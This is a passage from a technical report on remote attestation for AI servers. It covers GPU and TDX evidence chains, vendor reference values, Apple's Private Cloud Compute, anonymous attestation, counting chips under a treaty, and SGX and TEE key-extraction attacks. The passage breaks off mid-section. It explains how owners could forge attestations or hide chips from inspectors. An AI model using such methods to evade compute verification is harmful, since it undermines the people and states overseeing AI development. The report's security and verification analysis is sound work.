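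But somebody has to vouch for each entry. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains that a cloud operator can check whether code came from an approved repository and is the version meant for the machine. The operator's customers see little of this process, and for some layers even a specialist with the hardware at hand cannot see enough to vouch for the code.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how the H100 protects data. Nvidia had published the source code of its kernel driver, but not of the GPU's firmware or of the CUDA runtime, through which programs use the GPU. The researchers had to use patents and intercepted messages to infer what some components did. They identified six kinds of path between the processor and the GPU, but could not assess the security of the CUDA path because its code was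 closed. With the protection switched on, 1,042 of about 4.2 million register addresses still returned values to an untrusted host, and no public document explains what every register does. An outside verifier can therefore list the hash of this firmware but has to rely on Nvidia's account of what the firmware does.

### An evidence chain from processor to GPU

The evidence for a confidential virtual machine with an H100 comes from two manufacturers' hardware. On an Intel server it builds up like this:

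1. Intel's TDX module, the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines, hashes the new machine's initial memory.
2. As the machine starts, its virtual firmware and bootloader measure what they load and extend further registers, much as on a PC.
3. Software in the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates. They lead from the key that signs the GPU's reports, through a key fused into the chip, to Nvidia's root. The software uses its own copy of the root certificate and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others.
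4. The GPU signs a report with 64 measurement records and the version numbers of its driver and its built-in firmware. The GPU derives the signing key from a secret in the chip and from measurements of its firmware.
5. The software downloads the reference values for those versions from Nvidia, checks Nvidia's signature on them and compares them with the records.
6. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

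A server with eight GPUs produces eight reports with 512 records in total, but one set of reference values covers all eight GPUs if they run the same firmware. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems, the protection also encrypts the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

A remote verifier also needs to know that the two sets of evidence come from the same machine, since an owner might relay a GPU report from another one. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that puts the GPU report inside the TDX quote, so the processor's signature covers both. Each machine repeats the process about every 72 minutes.

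| Layer | What measures it | Who supplies the reference value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor firmware and TDX module | The processor | Intel |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Nothing, in the usual design | Nobody |
| Virtual firmware | The TDX module | Usually the cloud provider |
| Guest operating system and GPU driver | Virtual firmware and bootloader | Whoever built the image |
| GPU firmware | The GPU | Nvidia |
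| Libraries, container and serving code | Software in the guest | Whoever built the container |
| Weights and settings | Software in the guest, if it has instructions to do so | The model's owner or the operator |

The GPU driver is easy to overlook because Nvidia's "driver" reference values cover only the firmware that the driver loads into the GPU. The driver itself runs on the main processor, and only the measurement of the guest's software can reveal a change to it. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that GPU attestation still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. A verifier that didn't check the guest's measurement could accept a genuine GPU controlled by a driver that leaks the keys for the GPU's encrypted traffic.

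Attesting the container takes a further step. Imamura describes a design that uses a policy listing the container images that may run. The host supplies the policy's hash when the virtual machine starts, and the processor includes that hash in its report. A program in the guest checks the policy against the hash before starting any container. The verifier therefore needs reference values for the guest, the policy and the container image.

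Configuration settings can fall outside these checks, as Trail of Bits found when it audited WhatsApp's design. According to Gloria Z, Tinfoil addresses this by committing to a configuration file in the guest's startup command, which the launch measurement covers. The first program to run enforces the file's requirements, fetches the GPU attestations and adds the results to the signed report.

A verdict from a commercial attestation service may cover very little of the table. In *Move fast, make shit*, the Google engineer who blogs as deeglaze wrote that Intel's service confirmed that a TDX quote was genuine and that the TDX firmware had no known security problem, but did not check the guest's measurements. Microsoft's service passed on the measurements Microsoft considered important and left the customer to find reference values for them. A customer could get a pass from either service even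 if nobody had compared the guest's software with a list.

### Reference values from the chip vendor

Most PC makers never published reference values for their firmware, but Nvidia produces a signed manifest of them with every build of its GPU driver and built-in firmware. Nvidia says the manifests cover hardware settings, firmware, the GPU's state during startup and while running, microcode loaded by the driver, and some signed data in a proprietary structure. This solves the distribution problem that stopped outsiders from checking PCs. It also concentrates trust in Nvidia, which makes the chip, certifies its key, writes the firmware and supplies the reference values. Intel describes an arrangement in which Nvidia's service also compares the GPU's evidence with those values, while Intel's service handles the processor.

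The formats for reference values are less settled than their supply. Under the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model*, a manifest identifies its issuer, the product and the party that produced the values. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing a format called CoRIM, which lets different suppliers sign values for their own components. Its wiki reports that in April 2025 only one Nvidia product, a network card, used CoRIM. The card's manifest had five measurements, one of them undocumented, and did not put the product's identity where a general-purpose verifier would look for it. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that the company's networking manifests follow a draft of the standard and may change when the standard is final.

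Manifests do not prevent false alarms. Nvidia repairs some H100-generation chips by permanently disabling faulty memory channels. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and a repaired chip running any of five older driver builds could fail attestation even though nobody had tampered with it. The fix was to install a newer driver, which needed its own reference values. Attestation also fails if Nvidia has no manifest for the installed version, as Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* explains.

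Such mistakes cost more in a data centre than on a PC. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single faulty signal could lead to the rejection of hardware worth millions, and that an AI supercomputer needs almost every component working to run at all. An operator might therefore be tempted to ignore failures. A verifier would also need some way to tell a repaired chip from an altered one.

### Apple publishes its builds

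Apple avoided many of these gaps by making nearly the whole stack itself. Its Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The servers originally used only Apple's chips and a purpose-built version of its operating system. As deeglaze points out, the right reference values are much easier to know when one company controls everything from the firmware up.

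Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production build (quoted in Willison, 2024), and it adds each build's measurements to a transparency log. An iPhone sends a request only after checking that the server has attested to software in the log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out loading additional software while a server is running, so a server cannot pass the check and then install something else by an approved route.

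According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can list the releases, check the log, download the images and run them in a simulated server, which answers requests with demonstration models.

The published image still doesn't determine all of the service's behaviour. The contents list of Apple's security guide, which ConductAtlas copied in July 2026, includes settings that Apple can change at run time and files that servers fetch from the cloud. The list also says that source code is available only for certain security-critical components. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warned at the outset that Apple's custom, proprietary software would make outside audits much harder.

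In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. This is a better test for the rest of the industry, because no single company makes all the parts. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes three additions to ordinary confidential computing that matter here:

- Apple treats the host's firmware and operating system as software that it has to publish, instead of relying on TDX to keep them out.
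- Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service.
- Where a compromised component could leak user data, at least two independent vendors' hardware must vouch for the software.

Apple wrote that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple developed an open-source host stack so that outsiders could inspect it. Yet deeglaze had been certain that no cloud provider would publish its whole host infrastructure, for fear of helping competitors. A large enough customer can evidently get a host stack that outsiders can read, though a smaller one probably could not have asked for it.

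Google has a comparable service, Private AI Compute, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports plans to let it remember users across their devices. Apple's original design deleted a user's data after each request, so the user only had to trust the build that handled the request. With a stored memory, the user also has to trust later builds, unless the design prevents those builds from reading it.

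Google's business customers can run their own containers in Confidential Space, which now also supports H100 GPUs. Since June 2026, they can have Intel check the attestation evidence (Lugani and Narjala 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*). A customer who built the container already knows its hash, but someone who only uses that customer's service does not, and deeglaze doubts that knowing a container's hash is much use on its own.

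### What a transparency log proves

A transparency log has a running summary hash that covers every earlier entry, much as a PCR covers every earlier measurement. Anyone who has kept an old summary can check that the company has not removed any entries since. If all users see the same log, the company cannot give one person a special build without publishing the build's measurement for everyone or failing that person's check.

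This is valuable against a government that orders a company to spy on one customer. But a log does not show that anyone has examined a build. The Trusted Computing Group makes the same distinction and adds that a hash means something only when it leads to an audit or software that people can inspect. If a state forced a provider to send the same malicious build to every user, the log would list it like any other build.

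The timing of publication also matters. Apple's original commitment, as ComputerBase quotes it, gave the company up to 90 days to publish an image, so Apple could have stopped using a build before publishing it. deeglaze suggests publishing signed binaries at least two weeks before using them, so that researchers can compare them with the previous release, but admits that reverse engineering is expensive and that a patient attacker might accept the risk.

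People do examine Apple's builds. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw that an outside researcher found with Apple's tools. This is good evidence both that publication attracts scrutiny and that published software can be unsafe. In a report commissioned and published by Apple (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young gives a formal opinion on Apple's controls over the system that prepares its servers. That opinion is useful to someone who worries about careless staff, but it doesn't replace examining the code.

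The Trusted Computing Group proposes one trusted audit that all of a vendor's customers can rely on, so that they share the cost. This is far more practical for an AI company than it was for PCs, because the company has few images. At one release a week, an auditor would have 52 releases a year to examine, and most would differ only slightly from the one before.

### Why model weights are the hard case

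Model weights add very little to the list of hashes. A company that offers ten models and replaces each twice a year would add 20 hashes a year. But the hash of a secret model identifies a file that outsiders cannot examine, and they would learn little from it even if they could. A skilled reader can find a back door in source code, or even in a compiled program, but nobody can tell from reading billions of weights whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

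Testing the model helps, but it can't answer every question. For example, Trail of Bits notes that nobody can formally prove that data was removed from a trained model just by querying it. A hash also doesn't show how much the model has changed. A harmless correction and a fine-tuning run that removes safety training both produce a completely different hash, so each new version needs testing from the beginning. If the parties agree on the tests, an attestable audit could run them on the secret file and sign the results.

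Even identifying a model takes care. Gloria Z warns that a badly designed hashing scheme can give two quite different models the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function. Suppose a toy model has the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a two-by-two grid, and the scheme hashes only the sequence of numbers. If the server fills the grid row by row, the model turns the input (10, 1) into (12, 34). If it fills the grid column by column, the same input gives (13, 24). The scheme therefore has to cover the arrangement as well as the numbers. It also has to hash the model in the form that runs. Operators often quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory, and a hash taken before that step does not describe the model they run.

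### Serving finished models and training new ones

Companies that serve models want to keep the software the same across thousands of machines, and they can remove most of what an ordinary server contains. Gloria Z describes images that contain only a kernel, a startup program and the application, with no package manager and no way for staff to log in. Such an image is much more like the fixed system of a game console than like a PC.

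Research is different because researchers change code as a routine part of their work. Suppose a laboratory has 200 researchers and each tries five versions of a training program every working day. In a year of 250 working days, they produce 250,000 versions, each with its own hash. That is about 600 times the 416 hashes of the operator that replaces every layer weekly. The laboratory can record all the hashes automatically, but no outsider could examine so many programs, and publishing the programs would give away the research.

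A laboratory can avoid some of this by moving the parts that change out of the code. PAL\*M, built by Chantasantitam and colleagues, keeps the same measured software in the virtual machine and takes the model design, data and settings as inputs. A verifier needs only one reference value for the program, however many models a company fine-tunes with it. This works for routine training, but the fixed program cannot run a new training method.

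Attestation could instead cover only the layers beneath the research code. If a treaty limits computation, a trusted meter in those layers could count it without identifying the program. The meter would have to be out of the researchers' reach, since their code changes every day and could otherwise interfere with the count. The count would not show what the laboratory was training. To check compliance with rules about the content of training, the verifier could keep hashes of the code and later demand the code behind a random sample, as Cankaya proposes for network traffic. The laboratory would then have to keep every version of its code and show some versions to an examiner it trusted with its secrets.

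### A trial at one laboratory

The best test would be to follow all of one AI company's servers for six months and measure how much of their work an outside verifier could match to known values. The verifier should count that work in GPU hours, because a single training run can use more computing than thousands of small jobs. It should report serving and training separately, and record how often an honest server failed verification after an update or a repair.

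A match would need a strict definition. The verifier would have to account for every layer in the table, including the host, the GPU driver and the settings. It should also distinguish software that an independent party had examined from software for which it had only the supplier's hash. Otherwise, a company could reach 100% by publishing hashes of programs that nobody else had seen.

The share that must match depends on the verifier. A customer needs a match only for the server handling their request. A state enforcing a treaty needs nearly all servers to match, because even 1% of a large data centre could be enough for a serious violation. If more than 99% of serving hours matched but only a third of training hours did, hash lists would work for checking how a company uses its finished models, but not for checking the new models it is developing.

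## Anonymous or identified devices: privacy certificate authorities and Direct Anonymous Attestation

A verifier needs proof that the key signing the measurements is in genuine hardware. Otherwise, a program imitating a security chip could sign them, and checking them against a list of good hashes would be useless. The simplest proof is a certificate for a key unique to the chip. But then every verifier can recognise the chip, and verifiers who compare records can track its owner from one service to another.

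*Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) considers putting the same secret key in every TPM. Verifiers would be unable to tell TPMs apart, but if someone extracted the key from one chip and published it, fake TPMs would also pass as real. The attestation keys shared by groups of Android phones had a milder form of this weakness.

### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that each of its forthcoming Pentium III processors would have a unique serial number, which was supposed to make online transactions safer. Users could switch the number off, but it came back on whenever the PC restarted. On 25 January three privacy groups (Junkbusters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Privacy International) announced a boycott because the number would let others track people online without their knowledge. CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999)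 reported that Intel agreed the same day to keep the number off until a user turned it on.

Junkbusters continued the boycott. In February, Intel said that many makers of consumer PCs were shipping them with the processor serial number turned off, but that this was not an issue for corporate users. CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reports that Junkbusters then accused Intel of deceiving the public.

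In May 2000 Intel confirmed that its next processor would not have a serial number. It denied that privacy groups had forced the decision, though a spokesman admitted to "an element of negativity". Demand had also been weak. The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) quotes a Microsoft spokesman who knew of no software company that had used the number. Intel now preferred other technologies, including those of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which it had helped found a few months after the boycott. The alliance was about to put another unique identifier in every PC, so the dispute over the serial number probably explains some of its care over privacy.

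### How a Privacy CA works

The new identifier was the TPM's endorsement key. To keep it from verifiers, the owner can create any number of attestation keys and have a privacy certificate authority (Privacy CA) certify them. Lee-Thorp describes the exchange:

1. The TPM creates an attestation key and signs a request that links it to a name the owner has chosen.
2. The PC's software adds the TPM's endorsement certificate and the other certificates for the machine. It encrypts everything for the Privacy CA and sends it.
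3. The Privacy CA checks the certificates and writes a new one for the attestation key. The new certificate does not mention the endorsement key.
4. The Privacy CA encrypts the new certificate with a one-time key. It then encrypts the one-time key, together with a hash of the attestation key, so that only the matching endorsement key can decrypt them.
5. The TPM decrypts them and checks that the hash belongs to the attestation key in the request. Only then does it release the one-time key, and the PC can read its new certificate.

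Step 4 stops an impostor who sends a copy of someone else's endorsement certificate, because the impostor cannot decrypt the reply. If an owner uses one attestation key for a bank and another for a shop, the two have no common identifier to compare.

The Privacy CA can also act against stolen keys. If someone publishes an endorsement key, the Privacy CA stops accepting it. A flood of requests with the same endorsement key suggests that many people are using a copy.

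### Why hardly anyone ran one

A Privacy CA has to be online whenever a machine needs a new attestation key, yet it must be as secure as an ordinary certificate authority, which normally works offline. Its records also show which attestation keys belong to the same TPM. If the CA shares those records with verifiers, or someone steals them, the owner is no longer anonymous. In *A short introduction to TPMs*, the Linux developer who blogs as mjg59 pointed out that an intruder could use a Privacy CA both to forge attestations and to find out which websites a person visited.

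A Privacy CA could delete its records after issuing each certificate, but then it could not revoke the certificates of a whole series of TPMs that turned out to be faulty. Researchers from Graz University of Technology note this problem in ETISS's *Research Workshop on Challenges for Trusted Computing* (2008). They proposed that a Privacy CA attest to its customers that it was running software with the promised deletion policy. Their design needed another party to check the Privacy CA's TPM, since the CA could not credibly vouch for its own.

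At the same workshop, researchers from Royal Holloway, University of London, said it was unclear what business model could support a commercial Privacy CA. Nobody had settled which of the many certificate authorities involved would be liable for a mistake. The researchers also expected authorities to hesitate before announcing a suspected key theft, because a false accusation could bring legal trouble.

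Most TPMs also lacked the endorsement certificate that a Privacy CA would have checked. According to ETISS, only Infineon's had one in 2008. *History of the TPM* explains that manufacturers had put the certificate on the PC's hard disk, where IT departments often erased it when they installed their own software. TPM 1.2 therefore added permanent memory, usually about 2 kilobytes. Even in 2013, mjg59 knew of suitable certificates only for recent chips from Infineon and STMicroelectronics. Adding a certificate later is a poor substitute because the certifier may no longer be able to confirm that the key came from a genuine chip.

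The Graz researchers ran a Privacy CA from 2007, and IAIK's *Trusted Computing for the Java(tm) Platform* announced a new demonstration server in April 2009. In 2013 mjg59 wrote that no public and trusted Privacy CA existed. Up to that date, there appears to have been one university's demonstration service and no commercial Privacy CA.

### Direct Anonymous Attestation

Privacy groups complained about the missing Privacy CAs, and the Trusted Computing Group responded by adding Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) to TPM 1.2. The cryptographers Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen had published the scheme in 2004. An issuer checks each TPM once and gives it a credential. The TPM can then prove to any number of verifiers that it has a credential, without contacting the issuer again. Even if an issuer and a verifier pool their records, they should not be able to tell which TPM they are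 dealing with.

In slightly simplified form, a TPM gets its credential like this:

1. The TPM chooses a secret number *f*, which never leaves the chip.
2. It sends the issuer U = R^f × S^v′ mod n, where R, S and n are public numbers and v′ is a random number that hides *f*. It also proves that U has this form.
3. The issuer checks that the TPM is genuine. It then chooses a random number v″ and a random prime *e*, and computes A = (Z ÷ (U × S^v″))^(1/e) mod n, where Z is another public number. Only the issuer can compute this root, because only the issuer knows the two primes whose product is n.
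4. The TPM and its PC now have A, *e* and v = v′ + v″, which satisfy

A^e × R^f × S^v = Z mod n

This is the issuer's signature on *f*, although the issuer has never seen *f*. To use it with a verifier, the PC multiplies A by a random power of S and adjusts v so that the equation still holds, which makes A look different every time. The TPM and the PC then prove in zero knowledge that they know numbers satisfying the equation. The TPM uses this proof to sign an attestation key, which can sign quotes.

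The verifier also receives a pseudonym:

N = z^f mod P

P is a public prime, and z is a number derived from a name that the verifier chooses. The proof also covers N, so the TPM cannot use a different *f* for the pseudonym.

### Two chips, two verifiers and a leak

In this example, P is 23, chip A's secret is 5, and chip B's secret is 8. The bank changes its name every day by adding the date.

| Name | z | Chip A's pseudonym | Chip B's pseudonym |
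| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank, Monday morning | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Bank, Monday evening | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Bank, Tuesday | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| Shop, Monday | 3 | 13 | 6 |

On Monday evening the bank recognises the chip that sent 9 in the morning, but it cannot link that chip to the 2 it receives on Tuesday or to the shop's 13. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trial and error, but in Camenisch's example parameters P has 1,632 bits and the secret about 200.

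Chip A also has to prove that it knows the secret number behind its pseudonym 9. It chooses a random number, say 7, and sends 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. The bank replies with a random challenge, say 3. The chip answers with 7 − 3 × 5 = −8, which is equivalent to 3 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23. The bank checks that 2³ × 9³ mod 23 is also 13. The random 7 hides the secret 5 from the bank. Anyone who could answer two different challenges after sending the same 13 could calculate the secret from the two answers, so a cheater who doesn't know the secret can succeed only by guessing the challenge in advance. The larger proofs in DAA combine several steps of this kind, with a hash in place of the bank's challenge.

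Suppose someone extracts chip A's secret, 5, and publishes it. Without asking the issuer, the bank can compute 2⁵ mod 23 = 9 and refuse that pseudonym on Monday, and the shop can compute 3⁵ mod 23 = 13 and refuse that one.

A thief who keeps the secret private is harder to catch. If the thief sells access to a thousand people, the bank may see pseudonym 9 suspiciously often in one day, but only if the bank keeps the same name. Changing its name hourly gives customers more privacy but makes the bank less likely to notice the repeated use. If the bank lets each TPM choose z at random, it cannot count repeated uses.

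### Elliptic curves, EPID and flawed proofs

The original scheme required a lot of computation for a cheap chip, so the TPM did only the steps that security depended on and left the rest to the PC. Malicious software on the PC could therefore destroy the owner's anonymity, though it could not produce an attestation without the TPM. *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Chen and Li, 2008) proposed a version based on elliptic curves, with much shorter keys and signatures. TPM 2.0 supports elliptic-curve DAA and allows for several variants.

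Intel used a relative of DAA called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) to sign attestations from SGX, its TEE for single programs. EPID can block a misbehaving chip even if nobody has extracted its secret. If a chip misuses a service under the pseudonym 9 from the example, the service can put 9 and its z of 2 on a list. Every chip must then prove that 2^f is not 9, which chip A cannot do. According to Sfyrakis and Gross, Intel supplied the key for checking the signatures and kept control of SGX attestation as a whole, so everyone still depended on Intel even though users were anonymous.

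Researchers later found weaknesses in several versions:

- Smyth, Ryan and Chen, in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, found a privacy flaw in the original scheme that someone could exploit just by watching, and proposed a fix.
- Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2016), in *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited*, identified errors in the security proofs of several elliptic-curve schemes.
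- Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, in *One TPM to Bind Them All*, reported that the published proofs for the TPM 2.0 interfaces were incorrect and that the interfaces themselves weakened the protection of the chip's secret.

These discoveries came about a decade after DAA entered the TPM specification, so they do not explain its slow start.

### Why identifiable certificates returned

DAA mainly benefits the user, but the verifier decides whether to accept it. FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity, argued that companies selling films and music had no interest in anonymous customers. It expected DAA to reach few people as long as the TPM specifications also allowed a trusted third party, and wanted that option removed.

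DAA would only add work for companies that attest their own laptops and servers, because they want to know which machine has failed. The Royal Holloway researchers thought most of the certificate problems would disappear inside a single company, where nobody has to agree on liability with outsiders.

On consumer devices, the platform vendor took over much of the Privacy CA's job. Apple certifies keys for App Attest, Google supplies attestation certificates for Android, and Microsoft certifies attestation keys for Windows PCs. These companies have reason to pay for the service because it makes their platforms more useful to developers and employers. The Trusted Computing Group had imagined neutral third parties in this role, which these companies are not, and Apple's service does not help a user who wants to be anonymous to Apple.

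Endorsement certificates have become common. The Linux distribution Debian packages the root certificates of Infineon, Intel, Nuvoton, NationZ and others with its TPM software. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024) was a draft of a further revision to the certificَate format. For SGX, Intel replaced EPID with ordinary certificates and closed the service that checked EPID signatures. Some interest in DAA remained. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2021), a draft, describes how a DAA issuer would fit into the modern attestation architecture.

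### Counting AI chips

Most of the privacy problem disappears when the machine is an AI server, because identifying a server does not expose a person's browsing habits. A verifier who wants to count chips also needs to tell them apart, which the key fused into each Nvidia H100 already allows. But the owner may still object to revealing its fleet, and the pseudonyms in DAA could help with that. The rest of this section analyzes how they might do so and does not describe an existing proposal.

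Suppose two customers of a cloud provider each see the identities of 200 GPUs, randomly chosen from the provider's fleet, and find four GPUs on both lists. They can estimate that the provider has 200 × 200 ÷ 4 = 10,000 GPUs, a number the provider may regard as a trade secret. Completely anonymous attestation would prevent this, but a customer who had rented eight GPUs could not tell whether one GPU had answered eight times. If each GPU instead used a different pseudonym with each customer, that customer would see eight pseudonyms, and two customers comparing lists would find no pseudonyms in common.

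A state might object more strongly than a cloud provider, because a register of its chips would reveal their locations. For an annual inspection, the parties to a treaty could agree on a name that includes the year and use it in every data centre. Each chip would then have exactly one pseudonym for that inspection. If a country had received 10,000 certified chips and secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere, the remaining 9,900 could produce only 9,900 pseudonyms, even if they answered from several buildings. The pseudonyms would change the next year, so the inspectors could not follow a chip from year to year.

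They would know that 100 chips were missing, but could find out which ones only by identifying the 9,900 that had responded. Camenisch describes an option, originally for anonymous credentials, in which the proof includes the user's identity, encrypted for a third party that can reveal it after misuse. A treaty could give this power to a neutral body and limit it to cases where the count fell short. The treaty would also need a rule for chips that had broken down, perhaps requiring the owner to hand them over.

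An issuer would still have to certify every chip, preferably in the factory. Both sides would have to trust the issuer, because it could secretly give out 100 extra credentials and help the owner replace the missing chips with software. That trust would be difficult if one side's chip industry controlled the certificates. The pseudonyms would also provide no information about chips that had never received a credential.

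An owner might not need a dishonest issuer if they could extract the secrets from the 100 chips before hiding them. Software could then answer in place of the hidden chips, and the inspectors would still count 10,000 different pseudonyms. Blocking leaked secrets would not help, because the owner would never publish them. The owner could defeat a register of identified chips in the same way. Either method of counting works only if an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time cannot extract the chips' secrets.

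## Whether the hardware keeps its keys: Intel SGX's retreat from PCs

Researchers have repeatedly extracted secret keys from security hardware in their own possession. In 2025 one group obtained attestation keys from Intel's server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. An owner who can do the same can sign a false attestation that will pass a verifier's signature check.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the industry's second attempt at attesting ordinary PCs, has a long public record of such attacks. SGX avoided many of the problems that had held back the TPM and Palladium. The verifier had only one small program to recognise, Intel ran a service that checked the attestations, and a popular film player relied on them. Intel still dropped SGX from its main PC processors after five generations.

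### A much smaller program to measure

SGX lets a program set up an enclave, a protected area of memory that the rest of the PC cannot read. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) explains that a verifier has to trust only the processor, its firmware and the software inside the enclave, even if the operating system is full of viruses. Palladium had a similar aim, but it needed a second kernel and changes to several other parts of the PC.

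A company sends a secret to an enclave on a customer's PC like this:

1. The customer starts the program, which comes without any secrets. The processor hashes the enclave's code and data as it loads them.
2. The company's server sends a challenge containing a nonce.
3. The enclave prepares a reply with a temporary encryption key. It asks the processor for a report that contains the enclave's hash and a hash of the reply.
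4. A special enclave supplied by Intel checks that the report came from the same machine and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The server checks the signature, the enclave's hash and the nonce. It then encrypts the secret so that only the enclave can read it.

The report also identifies the company that signed the enclave, so a verifier can accept an update without adding a new hash to a list. This removed most of the work that had made PCs hard to attest. It was still unclear whether anyone wanted the protection and whether the keys would stay secret.

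### Film playback and its end

Intel introduced SGX in 2015 with its sixth-generation Core processors, known as Skylake. At first, SGX worked on only some of them, as Cutress (2015) reported that October in *Software Guard Extensions on Specific Skylake CPUs Only*. Software companies therefore could not assume that even a new PC had SGX.

SGX's best-known use on PCs was playing Ultra HD (4K) Blu-ray films. CyberLink's PowerDVD kept the discs' decryption keys in an enclave, which was meant to stop the PC's owner from reading them. Palladium had also begun as a way to protect films.

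Intel removed SGX from its Core processors starting with the eleventh generation. Intel confirmed in a support article that PCs with these processors could not play Ultra HD discs, though ordinary Blu-ray discs without copy protection still worked. Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* cites a table showing the change on page 51 of the twelfth-generation data sheet.

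Owners of older PCs could lose playback too. CyberLink's *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* warns that new versions of Windows or Intel's drivers might end support for SGX. It suggests staying with processors from the seventh to the tenth generation and checking each update before installing it. Customers who had bought the player and the discs therefore had a reason to avoid updates.

Intel kept SGX in its server processors. In *Rising to the Challenge*, Intel vice president Rao described it as "full steam ahead" on Xeon, and Intel later wrote that it had no plans to drop SGX from its Xeon Scalable line. Intel also introduced TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, on its Xeon processors.

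But Intel closed the original attestation service on 2 April 2025 because, it said, many of the products that used it were no longer supported. The service checked signatures made with EPID, an Intel scheme related to Direct Anonymous Attestation. According to Intel, data centre customers preferred ordinary signatures, which gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure.

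### Why Intel withdrew SGX from PCs

Rao's explanation was that Intel had moved to "purpose-built security technologies" for PCs, in line with what its partners and their customers needed. He did not mention security flaws. What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* attributed the change to recently discovered vulnerabilities, and added that it would affect few people because relatively few PCs had disc drives.

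Vulnerabilities alone are a weak explanation for Intel's removal of SGX from PCs, because SGX on servers has also needed repeated security fixes and Intel kept it there. But fixes are harder to deliver to PCs. Intel changes a processor's behaviour by updating its microcode, a layer of firmware, and PC makers distribute the new microcode in their own BIOS updates. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, an academic project's website (sgx.fail), examined six major SGX vulnerabilities and found that PC makers took almost two months to release a patch and never released one for some products. When a patch was available, each owner still had to install it.

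Demand was also stronger on servers. Rao's examples include a university that tested medical software on several organisations' patient data without exposing the data. Customers like these pay cloud companies for the protection, and cloud companies update their own machines. On PCs, the best-documented use was a film player that needed a drive most PCs lacked. Weak demand for a feature that was expensive to maintain probably explains the withdrawal better than any single flaw, although Intel's public explanation is too vague to confirm this.

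### The keys that got out

The table lists the main cases from 2018 to 2026 in which researchers extracted keys from TPMs and TEEs. It leaves out the leaked Android keys because some may have leaked through mishandling.

| Year and name | Product | What researchers obtained | Access and cost | Vendor's response | Time to recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018, Foreshadow | SGX on Intel processors | Attestation keys | Software on the machine | Microcode updates | PowerDVD still accepted unpatched PCs years later |
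| 2019, TPM-FAIL | Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip | Private signing keys | Software on the machine | Firmware updates | Fixes were ready at disclosure |
| 2022, ÆPIC Leak | SGX on Intel processors | Attestation keys and a blockchain's master key | An inexpensive PC | Microcode updates | 112 days after public disclosure |
| 2023, faulTPM | AMD's firmware TPM | The TPM's stored secrets | A few hours with the machine, about $200 | Physical attacks usually out of scope | No fix for existing chips |
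| 2025, WireTap | SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | An attestation key | Physical access, under $1,000 | Out of scope | No fix planned |
| 2025, TEE.fail | SGX and TDX on newer Xeon servers, and AMD's SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and a program's signing key on AMD | Physical access, under $1,000 | Out of scope | No fix possible on current Intel chips |

In a more doubtful case, the researcher Mark Ermolov announced in August 2024 that he had extracted two of SGX's root keys from an Intel processor. Mithril Security replied in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that the keys were still encrypted, so an attacker could not use them, and that the weakness affected only old processors such as Gemini Lake Refresh. Mithril Security has a commercial interest in confidential computing, but nobody appears to have used these keys to forge an attestation.

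The flaws that attackers could exploit with software alone were serious, but vendors could fix them. AMD plans no mitigations for the attacks on server chips that require physical access, and Intel has indicated that no microcode update can fix the processors now in use. These physical attacks matter most when the verifier distrusts whoever has the machine.

### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) examined whether hobbyists could afford to attack a modern server in *TEE.fail*, a poster for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Earlier research had put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000. The team built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

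The researchers extracted keys from Intel servers that had every security update and the best status that Intel's attestation system can report. They could then sign SGX and TDX attestations without protected hardware. On AMD's newest server processors, they took a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even though AMD had designed a feature of those processors to stop earlier attacks of this kind. The AMD result is smaller because the key belonged to the program and not to AMD's attestation system.

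The group tested what the stolen Intel keys were good for:

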